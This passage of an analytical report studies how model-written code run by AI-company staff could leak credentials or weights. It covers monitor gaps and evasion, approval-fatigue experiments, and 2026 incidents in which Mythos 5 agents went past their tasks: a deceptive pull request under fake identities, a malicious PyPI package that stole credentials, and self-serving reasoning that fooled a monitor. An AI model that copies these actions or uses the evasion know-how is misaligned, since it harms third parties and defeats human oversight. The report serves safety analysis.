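| Ordinary security tools, such as limits on network traffic | Moderate | Not rated separately |
| Extra security around model weights | Not applicable | Weak |
| Limited harm even if the attempt succeeds | Not applicable | Moderate |
| Poor ability to fund and run itself afterwards | Not applicable | Weak |

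The case against self-exfiltration relies more on monitoring than on barriers. Anthropic expected that a model attempting something so complicated would make its plan obvious in its written reasoning and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. This is persuasive for an agent that carries out a theft one command at a time while being monitored, but less so for a script that a person runs later. The script produces no written reasoning as it runs, and if it fails, the researcher sees an error message and may just ask the model to fix it.

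Limits on outgoing data would still apply to the log script, and Anthropic noted that employees watching for jobs with unusual outgoing traffic might catch a theft of weights. The company's rating of the extra security around weights as only a weak factor is therefore a little uncomfortable, although the rating reflects how much that security contributes to one argument, not how hard the weights are to steal.

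The report also describes two hypothetical extremes. Anthropic would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if people always closely reviewed and revised the models' work and the models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. The Claude Code team's goal of at most one person per change falls between these extremes, and is closer to the second than mandatory human review would be.

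Anthropic acknowledged that its monitors did not cover every internal use, that it had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably staff report bad behaviour, and that it had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end. In its April update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that a METR staff member had spent three weeks trying to evade the monitoring system, and that the best of the attack strategies escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to discover and exploit such weaknesses reliably unless someone told it about them. When models generated the attacks, the monitor caught 14 of 15.

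A second set of filters then removes most of the alerts, and researchers read only about 50 transcripts a week. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later filters did not pass them to a person, probably because they focused on signs of more serious misconduct. They could well also filter out an alert about a clean-up step that deleted last month's training logs.

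OpenAI reports broader monitoring. According to company figures cited by Carlucci and colleagues, its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, people review alerts within about 30 minutes, and the system escalated roughly 1,000 moderately serious cases over five months. The remaining traffic comes mostly from local or specially built set-ups. These figures do not measure how often employees run scripts on their own machines.

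### Gaps that a systems-safety analysis found

Risk reports focus on whether a model is dangerous and whether particular safeguards work. Carlucci and colleagues studied the organisation around the model, using engineering methods from industries such as aviation, where accidents can happen even when no single part has failed. They invented a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, and based its safeguards on public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. This company limits outgoing data, requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets, monitors its agents and has people review code before merging it.

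In the first stage, they checked whether the published descriptions fitted together. The documents covered access controls, sandboxes, monitoring and code review in some detail, but said much less about who is in charge of them. Four responsibilities had no named owner:

- deciding what the model may access as its role expands
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model
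- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents also named someone who could authorise a temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody who could narrow a deployment. Carlucci and colleagues noted that companies may well have such people and not mention them. An outsider still cannot check whether a duty is being carried out if the company does not say who is responsible for it. For transfers, the first gap is perhaps the most important, because somebody has to notice when a series of reasonable exceptions has given a research workstation access to nearly everything.

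In the second stage, the main reason a correct decision could still fail was delay. Someone may order the company to stop a model only after it has produced harmful output, because an alert waited in a queue or the approval took too long. How much a delay matters for a transfer depends on what the script is sending. Under the earlier assumptions, stealing a terabyte of weights over a gigabit connection takes more than two hours, so a review within 30 minutes could interrupt it, but a file of credentials takes less than a second to send.

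The third stage looked for ways in which working safeguards could weaken through normal use:

- **Drift in several controls at once.** Staff under pressure to work faster grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and leave the review requirements alone as the number of changes grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but all of them reduce the margin for error.
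- **A sudden change of model.** The company upgrades its agent overnight, while its monitors are still calibrated for the old one.
- **A codebase full of the agent's work.** The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard for judging its next change, so a consistent bias becomes harder to see.
- **Explanations that steer the reviewer.** The agent supplies a rationale along with the code, and the reviewer tends to confirm that rationale when an independent look would be more useful.

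The last pattern applies to the log script. If the model describes a step as "removing temporary files", the researcher is likely to read the code with that purpose in mind, and may not check which files it would remove on a workstation.

The analysis also gives some evidence against the most alarming possibility, that data leaves the company as a side effect of normal work. Carlucci and colleagues drafted this as a further pattern but dropped it as unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. This is moderately reassuring for a company that has those safeguards everywhere. However, the public documents behind the assumptions describe protection only against unsophisticated insiders and outsiders without a government's resources. A script written by a highly capable model and run under an employee's name could resemble a sophisticated insider, which the documented protection does not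 cover.

None of the four patterns requires a scheming model, which makes them more plausible, but nobody has shown that they occur at any particular company. The method used to identify them works best when analysts can watch people at work, whereas Carlucci and colleagues relied only on published descriptions of how the process should go. They recommended that companies disclose data that would settle the question, such as the number of agents' pull requests per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to sandbox rules. Under their proposal, companies would give the sensitive details to an auditor in confidence and publish only totals.

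### What the law requires

Some disclosure is voluntary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credited Anthropic's 186-page August report with revealing a lot that the company did not have to disclose. But three sets of rules now deal with the risks of companies using their own models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares them.

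Two American state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), have almost identical wording. Both require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate before they use such a model extensively inside the company, and must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

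Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer has to describe its safeguards and follow that description, so it would have to provide human review of every merged change only if it had promised to.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not clearly state whether this includes internal use. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act defines "use" to include use by the company itself. Companies that sign the Code must protect against insider threats, including a model's own attempts at exfiltration or sabotage. They must also describe to the European AI Office their security measures and how they use each model, including its part in developing or testing other models. The Code binds only its signatories, but other developers must still show that they comply with the Act.

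Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for the reports that these rules require. They organise it around two threats: a model that misbehaves by itself, and an employee who abuses their access. A researcher who runs a harmful script in good faith does not fit easily under either heading, since the researcher means no harm and the model takes no action on the workstation. Their guide also leaves out accidental failures, such as incorrect code for a task beyond the model's abilities, so it would not cover a script that deleted the logs by mistake. A company could apparently satisfy all the provisions they cite without counting the model-written scripts that its staff run.

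## Experiments on whether people stop dangerous code

Many of the safeguards that companies describe depend on a person noticing and refusing a dangerous command or a flawed change. Researchers have tested how often people do this, mostly with a coding agent's proposed commands and with code changes that need review. There is much less evidence about transfers of code out of the sandbox.

### One dangerous command among safe ones

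When a coding agent needs permission to run a command, it shows the user a prompt and waits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these prompts. A research vendor recruited and paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

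The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, a setting in which a classifier judges each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands that only the testers or only auto mode stopped, and the rest of this table is calculated from those counts.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
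| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, which is below their average refusal rate, so those commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

About 17% of testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve more actions, would produce this difference. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command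 at random, or how many testers saw it after 50 other prompts.

With so many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. However, the testers may not represent employees at work well. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Developers should recognise a destructive command, but testers without that background might not. The testers also had little to lose because the code and environment were not their own, and they may have been less careful than they would be on their own machines. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and most of these testers still approved the command.

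The results also don't show how often testers refused safe commands. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would catch about 14% of the dangerous ones. The classifier's 89% is also hard to judge without knowing how often it blocked safe commands, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its plans, which lets its agents work longer without interruption. This does not make the counts wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

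Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### When dangerous actions are common

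People did much better in two tests where they had more reason to expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 40,000 plays, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats. But about a third of the commands were threats, and the game told players to look for them. Some players succeeded by blocking nearly everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

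Players missed about 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35% of commands that reached beyond the task, such as one that reads a file of cloud credentials. The second kind is the greater worry with the log script, because reading a file looks harmless and breaks nothing.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as booking a ride or answering an email. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and Yan counted how many of those actions the participants allowed.

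One group decided whether to allow each of the 18 actions. They allowed about 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones (96 of 238), so they were clearly telling the two apart. Almost a third of their mistaken approvals were for phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, they allowed 32% of the overreaching actions.

For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, so reducing the number of prompts may not by itself make people stricter. A third group set their own rules in advance and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. Yan added some late recruits to the third group only,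 so comparisons with that group are weaker than the comparison between the other two.

The rarity of dangerous commands could explain much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's 13.6%, but we can't be confident that it explains all of it, because the participants, tasks and stakes also differed. Still, an employee at an AI company presumably sees very few dangerous commands among many safe ones, which is closer to Anthropic's design than to the game.

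### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts in real use, and its August announcement put the figure at 97%. A careful user could also approve prompts at these rates, so the figures don't prove carelessness.

If danger is rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how people treat safe requests. Suppose two users each see 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous. The first refuses all 10, along with 290 safe commands that would have wasted time. The second refuses one dangerous command and 299 safe ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the first has run no dangerous commands and the second has run nine.

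People may also have good reasons to approve the same thing repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their decisions about what to approve depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. A developer who approves every test in a disposable environment may have made one sensible judgement and applied it many times. But the paper warns designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may be fatigue.

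Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes for doing a task. The plan rejections show that users are willing to say no, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely they would look at a dangerous command.

The approval rate understates how much runs without anyone deciding on it, because it leaves out every prompt that users have turned off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. One common type of rule allows any Python program, which Anthropic regards as practically the same as allowing any command. Under such a rule, Claude Code could run all two hundred lines of the log script without asking.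 Auto mode sets these broad rules aside.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting may be a sensible way to supervise a long task, but it is less useful against a script that copies a credential, which could finish before anyone noticed a problem.

### The employee who ran a ready-made prompt

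In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with the emailed prompt, Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. That figure measures the model's behaviour, not how easily employees fall for such emails, and the evidence on these two questions is very uneven.

The prompt worked on the model in 24 of 25 runs, which rules out a fluke and suggests that it would work at least 80% of the time. All the runs used the same prompt, so they do not show how Claude would respond to other wordings or how another model would behave.

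There is only one result for people. The email looked like ordinary collaboration, and the request for credentials was one of several routine setup steps. Anthropic does not say whether the researcher approached anyone else. If this was the only attempt, the result is statistically compatible with almost any success rate above about 2.5%.

Even a rate that low could matter to a company. If each employee had an independent 2.5% chance of running the prompt, an attacker who emailed 100 of them would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

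Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing, which is plausible but untested. Staff who knew exactly what the working prompt was later shared it in Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack and might pick up the instructions, which could cause harm, so staff added a marker to the discussion that would show if an agent had done so.

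### How often reviewers notice security flaws

Code review gives people more information than a one-line command does, and usually more time. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested 146 people, mostly software practitioners, by having them review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The participants did not know that the study was about security.

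The researchers planted one of two security flaws in the code. Eighty reviewers received an SQL injection flaw, in which a program puts a user's input directly into a database query, allowing an attacker to insert commands. This is a textbook example, and 52 reviewers (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewers received code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Only 14 of them (21%) found this flaw, although it has the same basic cause and a similar remedy.

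Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and seven found the unchecked number, but 60 people still missed the flaw in their code. Some of them had mistaken an ordinary bug, also planted by the researchers, for the vulnerability. Participants got the warning and the second look together, so this part of the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

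In a later experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 reviewers to different instructions, so they could measure the instructions' effect. The reviewers received a 160-line code change for registering users of a website. It contained two flaws. One logged a user's password and email address when an error occurred, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm.

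| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking for a security review made a large difference, but neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about that mistake. Many of the others said they had focused on something else, such as the structure of the code. Some had assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

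This is encouraging, because an instruction is easy to give. However, the reviewers followed it only once. At a company, the same reminder might appear on thousands of changes and lose its effect, as permission prompts seem to. Reviewers who had the instruction also missed the logged password more than half the time. The researcher with the log script is more like the reviewers who had no instruction, because the researcher is trying to find out when training became unstable and nobody has mentioned security.

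In both experiments, volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code online, and most people who opened the experiments never completed them. Reviewers who know the codebase well may do better, and so may specialists. Two security engineers who tried out the second experiment found both flaws before reading the checklist. But the planted flaws were ordinary mistakes, and someone hiding harmful code would try to make it harder to spot.

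In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application with seven known ones. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Braz and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that security-focused review is not very effective.

Most of this research predates coding agents, but a small observational study suggests that the problem persists when a model writes the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security issues that the task had not mentioned. One noticed immediately that any user could alter another user's profile. The other asked the model whether there were further security concerns and learned of a type of attack they had not considered. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were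 satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Fourteen sessions are too few to establish a rate, but the second case again shows that raising the question of security can help.

### Whether AI help makes code less secure

Even if people miss a lot of flaws, their code may be no worse than what they would have written themselves. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lost at C* with 58 student programmers. Half had an assistant that suggested code as they typed, using an early OpenAI model called Codex, and the other half worked without one. Everyone had two weeks to write functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make and dangerous. Three of the researchers then read all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and counted the security bugs.

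The students with the assistant had slightly fewer severe bugs per line of code on average. The researchers' main test was whether they could rule out that this group's rate was more than 10% higher than the other group's. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the basic tests narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.06).

In the assisted group, students wrote about 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs, so they and the model made mistakes at similar rates. This is fairly good evidence that accepting a model's suggestions need not make code much less secure. People often infer otherwise from tests of models on their own. Sandoval and colleagues cite one study that found security bugs in 40% of an assistant's suggestions in contexts where such bugs were a risk, but that study didn't compare the assistant with people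 writing the same code.

The rate per line does not show the total number of severe bugs, which was higher among students with the assistant. They produced 204 functions that compiled, containing 451 severe bugs, while the other group produced 139, containing 290. A company whose staff produce much more code at the same error rate will have more flaws to find.

Sandoval (2026) cautions in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that "no worse than control" does not mean safe, since both groups wrote plenty of bugs. C is hard for everyone to write securely, which could hide a difference between the groups, and the result might differ for a web application. Another experiment, cited by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, did find that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

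That early assistant also worked very differently from a current agent. Codex suggested a few lines at a time, and each student decided whether to keep them, whereas the researcher received the entire log script at once and might never read it. The study also counted accidental bugs, so it provides no evidence about code that a model or an attacker made harmful on purpose.

### Approving a command, reading a change and running a file

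These experiments measure different judgements, and being good at one does not seem to make people good at another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference was not statistically significant.

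Knowing about the risks did not appear to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative.

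| | Approving a command | Reading a change | Running a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | One command, perhaps with an explanation | The lines that differ from the old version | A file name, and the code if they open it |
| What they must judge | Whether the action is acceptable here | Whether the code is correct and safe | Whether the program should have their access |
| What makes them stop | The agent waits for an answer | Someone or something requests a review | Often nothing |
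| Main direct evidence | Anthropic's 1,053 testers | 146 and 150 reviewers in Braz's experiments | None for scripts; one employee ran a prompt |

A short command can run a long program that the command itself doesn't show. In scalex.dev's game, the threat players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever the project has stored under the name "analyze". That included a step that sent data to an outside address. The text above the prompt showed this step, but 65% of players approved the command. A command to run the log script would look just as ordinary, because anything harmful would be inside the file.

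Files can also bring in other code. Willison imagines a malicious package with instructions for an agent to fetch model files using a second package before running the tests. The second package, also malicious, sends out all the data it can reach. Willison is not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this.

It would help if the researcher read the log script as carefully as a good reviewer reads a code change, but the researcher has to decide to do so. No agent is waiting for permission, no colleague has been asked to review the script, and the chart from the sandbox already looks right. A company could measure how often its staff catch suspicious code by adding a harmless example to some of the scripts its models supply, such as a line that tries to open a fake credential file, and counting how many people report or remove it before the script runs on their own machines.

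## Incidents in which trusted people or tools passed code on

In 2026, people and automated tools encountered harmful model-written code outside experiments, with real accounts and credentials at risk. In each incident below, a trusted person or tool accepted the code or ran it with access its author did not have. That is part of what would have to happen for the log script to do damage, although none of these incidents began with a researcher downloading a script. The oldest case, Stuxnet, did not involve a model, but it is the best-known example of code reaching an isolated network.

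### A malicious change to an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models with hacking exercises on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access, so this was not a sandbox escape.

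In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, the agent searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, published by the security company Socket, coincidental matches led it to two developers and a public project that had nothing to do with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine on the range would automatically install the project's next update, so it attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who install it.

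The agent submitted a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained a hidden program for downloading additional malicious code. It proposed the change under one invented identity and used another to pose as an independent user who had checked it and found it safe.

Reuters (2026) found that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the pull request and posted a public warning. The two fake accounts insisted that he was mistaken, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code. It confirmed his suspicions, and he stood by his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed that the pull request contained malware and closed it. AISI's summary of the outcome, that a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve the malicious code", leaves out Demir's role.

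SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir also ran the code, which he rightly suspected was harmful, in his own sandbox. The agent briefly executed commands inside his container but did not get out or obtain any credentials.

It is unclear from this whether the maintainer would have rejected the change without Demir's warning. AISI considers the margin between failure and success narrow in several of the cases because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In another incident, an AI agent using a contributor's account sent a misleading patch to Anaconda, a program that installs Linux, and a maintainer merged it. Williamson, a developer who described the case, said the agent's replies to objections had "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer". There is no sign that the agent meant the patch to be malicious,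 but the incident shows that a persistent agent can wear a reviewer down.

The AISI agent also sent five file transfers under false names, two of which contained malicious code, and AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened them. In a different run, an agent placed malicious package files in repositories processed by Dependabot, a GitHub service that keeps a project's software libraries up to date. Dependabot ran the agent's code in at least 53 of GitHub's containers, and AISI found no evidence that the code escaped from them. No person had approved running the code, so protection depended on the containers.

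In August, AISI reported that its investigation had found no evidence of real-world harm. By October, AISI (2026) had stated more firmly that the incident caused none.

If the maintainer had merged and released the change, the code would have gained the privileges of everyone who installed the update. In some ways, the researcher with the log script would be easier to deceive than the maintainer was. The maintainer was dealing with a stranger's public proposal, which Demir could also see, whereas the researcher asked for the script, has a chart that looks right, and works with code that no outsider will read.

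In other ways, the test exaggerates the danger. AISI had told the model to break into a network, and a request to analyse training logs contains no such instruction. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the prompt also put the intended starting point out of bounds, which may have led the agents to use more extreme methods. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no filters. Still, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, and AISI found that some agents acted this way even with correct instructions. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

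The agent may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious change, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

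Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. These were simulations, and models may behave differently when the consequences are real. But the results suggest that asking a model whether its script is safe may tell a researcher little about what it did while writing the script.

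### A malicious package that real systems installed

Another test of Mythos 5 did more damage. Anthropic was running the model on an exercise built by Irregular, which evaluates models' hacking abilities. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a model found setup instructions for the staff of an invented company. The instructions named a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it, expecting the invented company's computers to install it.

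Instead, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's automatic scanner, which installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems, including a database. The model had no information about this company when it uploaded the package.

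Anthropic describes only one of the 15 systems, the scanner, and does not say whether a person chose to install the package on any of the others. The incident is therefore good evidence that trusted tools will run harmful model-written code, but it provides very little evidence about whether people would.

The incident does include every technical step that a harmful transfer would need. Code written by a model left its environment, gained the privileges of the machine that ran it, and sent out data that the model could not have reached before. The company's scanner was looking for malware, whereas the researcher with the log script is not. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Demir's container and the company's scanner both ran code to inspect it, and the outcomes differed because only the scanner had credentials within reach.

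Anthropic at first regarded the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Early in the run, the model had written that uploading the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year as 2026.

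In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the model had believed. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge them real. Making the evidence clearer hardly changed the model's behavior until the evidence became unambiguous.

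Anthropic tested which of its safeguards would have caught the incident and found that its newer live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, would have done so reliably. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the reasoning made it appear that no real people were at risk. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that a model attempting to steal its own weights would probably make the plan obvious in its reasoning. The package incident weakens that argument, because a monitor can read a harmful plan in full and still fail to flag it when the reasoning includes an excuse.

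In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### Files that trusted programs ran outside the sandbox

The package had to go through a public registry to reach another company. A coding agent on a developer's own computer may have a much more direct way out of its sandbox, because programs outside the sandbox use the same project files. Most of the seven reported sandbox escapes that Commey cites happened this way.

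Two security advisories from early 2026 describe flaws of this type. In Claude Code, a program confined to the sandbox could leave behind settings that Claude Code would apply with the user's full privileges the next time it started. In Cursor, another coding tool, an agent misled by hidden instructions could alter Git's files so that Git would run the agent's commands during normal use. The developer did not have to approve or notice anything.

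Anthropic and Cursor both treated these as faults in their own products and released fixed versions. Docker instead warns users about the same general problem and leaves the checking to them.

A fix protects better than a warning because it does not depend on the user's attention. But these fixes protect only particular files, and a developer may use dozens of programs that read instructions from a project folder. Each new program can add a file that the sandbox's designers did not know to protect.

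The advisories describe possible attacks and don't report any on users. But they are among the closest matches to the log script in terms of access, because the code would run on a developer's own machine under the developer's name. They also involve even less human judgement. The researcher decides to run a script and could read it first, but a developer whose version-control software runs a hidden command makes no decision that training or a reminder could improve.

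### The outage linked to Amazon's Kiro agent

Model output can also do harm unintentionally through an employee's access. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system run by Amazon's cloud business had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would have.

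Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than expected. It called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, saying that a person or any other developer tool could have caused the same problem, and added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also described the event as very limited, affecting one service that customers use to analyse their spending, in a single region.

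Afterwards, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which are the ones that serve customers.

The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is ideal. They differ mainly over whether to call the cause "AI error" or "user error". Both describe a tool that acted with an engineer's permissions, and Amazon accepts that those permissions were wider than they should have been. The label matters little for containment, because narrower permissions would have limited the damage in either case.

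Kiro was acting directly on a live system, so nobody had moved its code out of a sandbox. Neither account suggests that data left the company or that the agent was pursuing its own aims. The outage most resembles the case in which the log script's clean-up step deletes last month's logs.

### Stuxnet and the people who carried it

The best-known case of code crossing into an isolated network is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that security researchers discovered in 2010. People wrote it, years before language models could write useful programs. It targeted industrial equipment at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment site whose control systems had no connection to the internet.

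Much of what is known comes from the worm's code, which several companies studied. A 2011 dossier by the security company Symantec describes how Stuxnet could copy itself onto USB drives and into the project files that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers. On a vulnerable Windows computer, viewing an infected drive's contents was enough to run the worm, so the person carrying it did not have to open a suspicious file. Once the worm reached the right controllers, it changed the speed of the motors they operated. It also hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controllers with their usual software, much as Thompson's altered compiler hid its changes from anyone reading the source.

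Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran.

No public record shows how the worm got into Natanz, so accounts of its entry are inferences. A common explanation is that contractors' staff unknowingly brought it in on a drive or laptop, which fits the infection records and the way the worm spread. Press reports since 2019, based on unnamed sources, describe an agent recruited by Dutch intelligence who helped get the worm inside. If these reports are right, at least one of the people involved may have been working for the attackers.

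The scale of the damage is uncertain too. Iran's president acknowledged in 2010 that malicious software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The common figure of about 1,000 destroyed centrifuges is an estimate based on inspection reports that Iran had removed roughly that many. Journalists have attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed it.

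The documented part supports the conclusion that disconnecting a network does not isolate it if people have to bring files in to do their work, even if those people are careful and loyal. Stuxnet's developers had to find flaws in Windows and design a worm that relied on someone to move it, whereas the log script requires no such ingenuity because the researcher already intends to run it.

### Whether this has happened at an AI company

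The log script would become a theft only if a model wrote harmful code, a staff member ran it without knowing it was harmful, and the code used that person's access to send data out. Each incident includes some of these elements.

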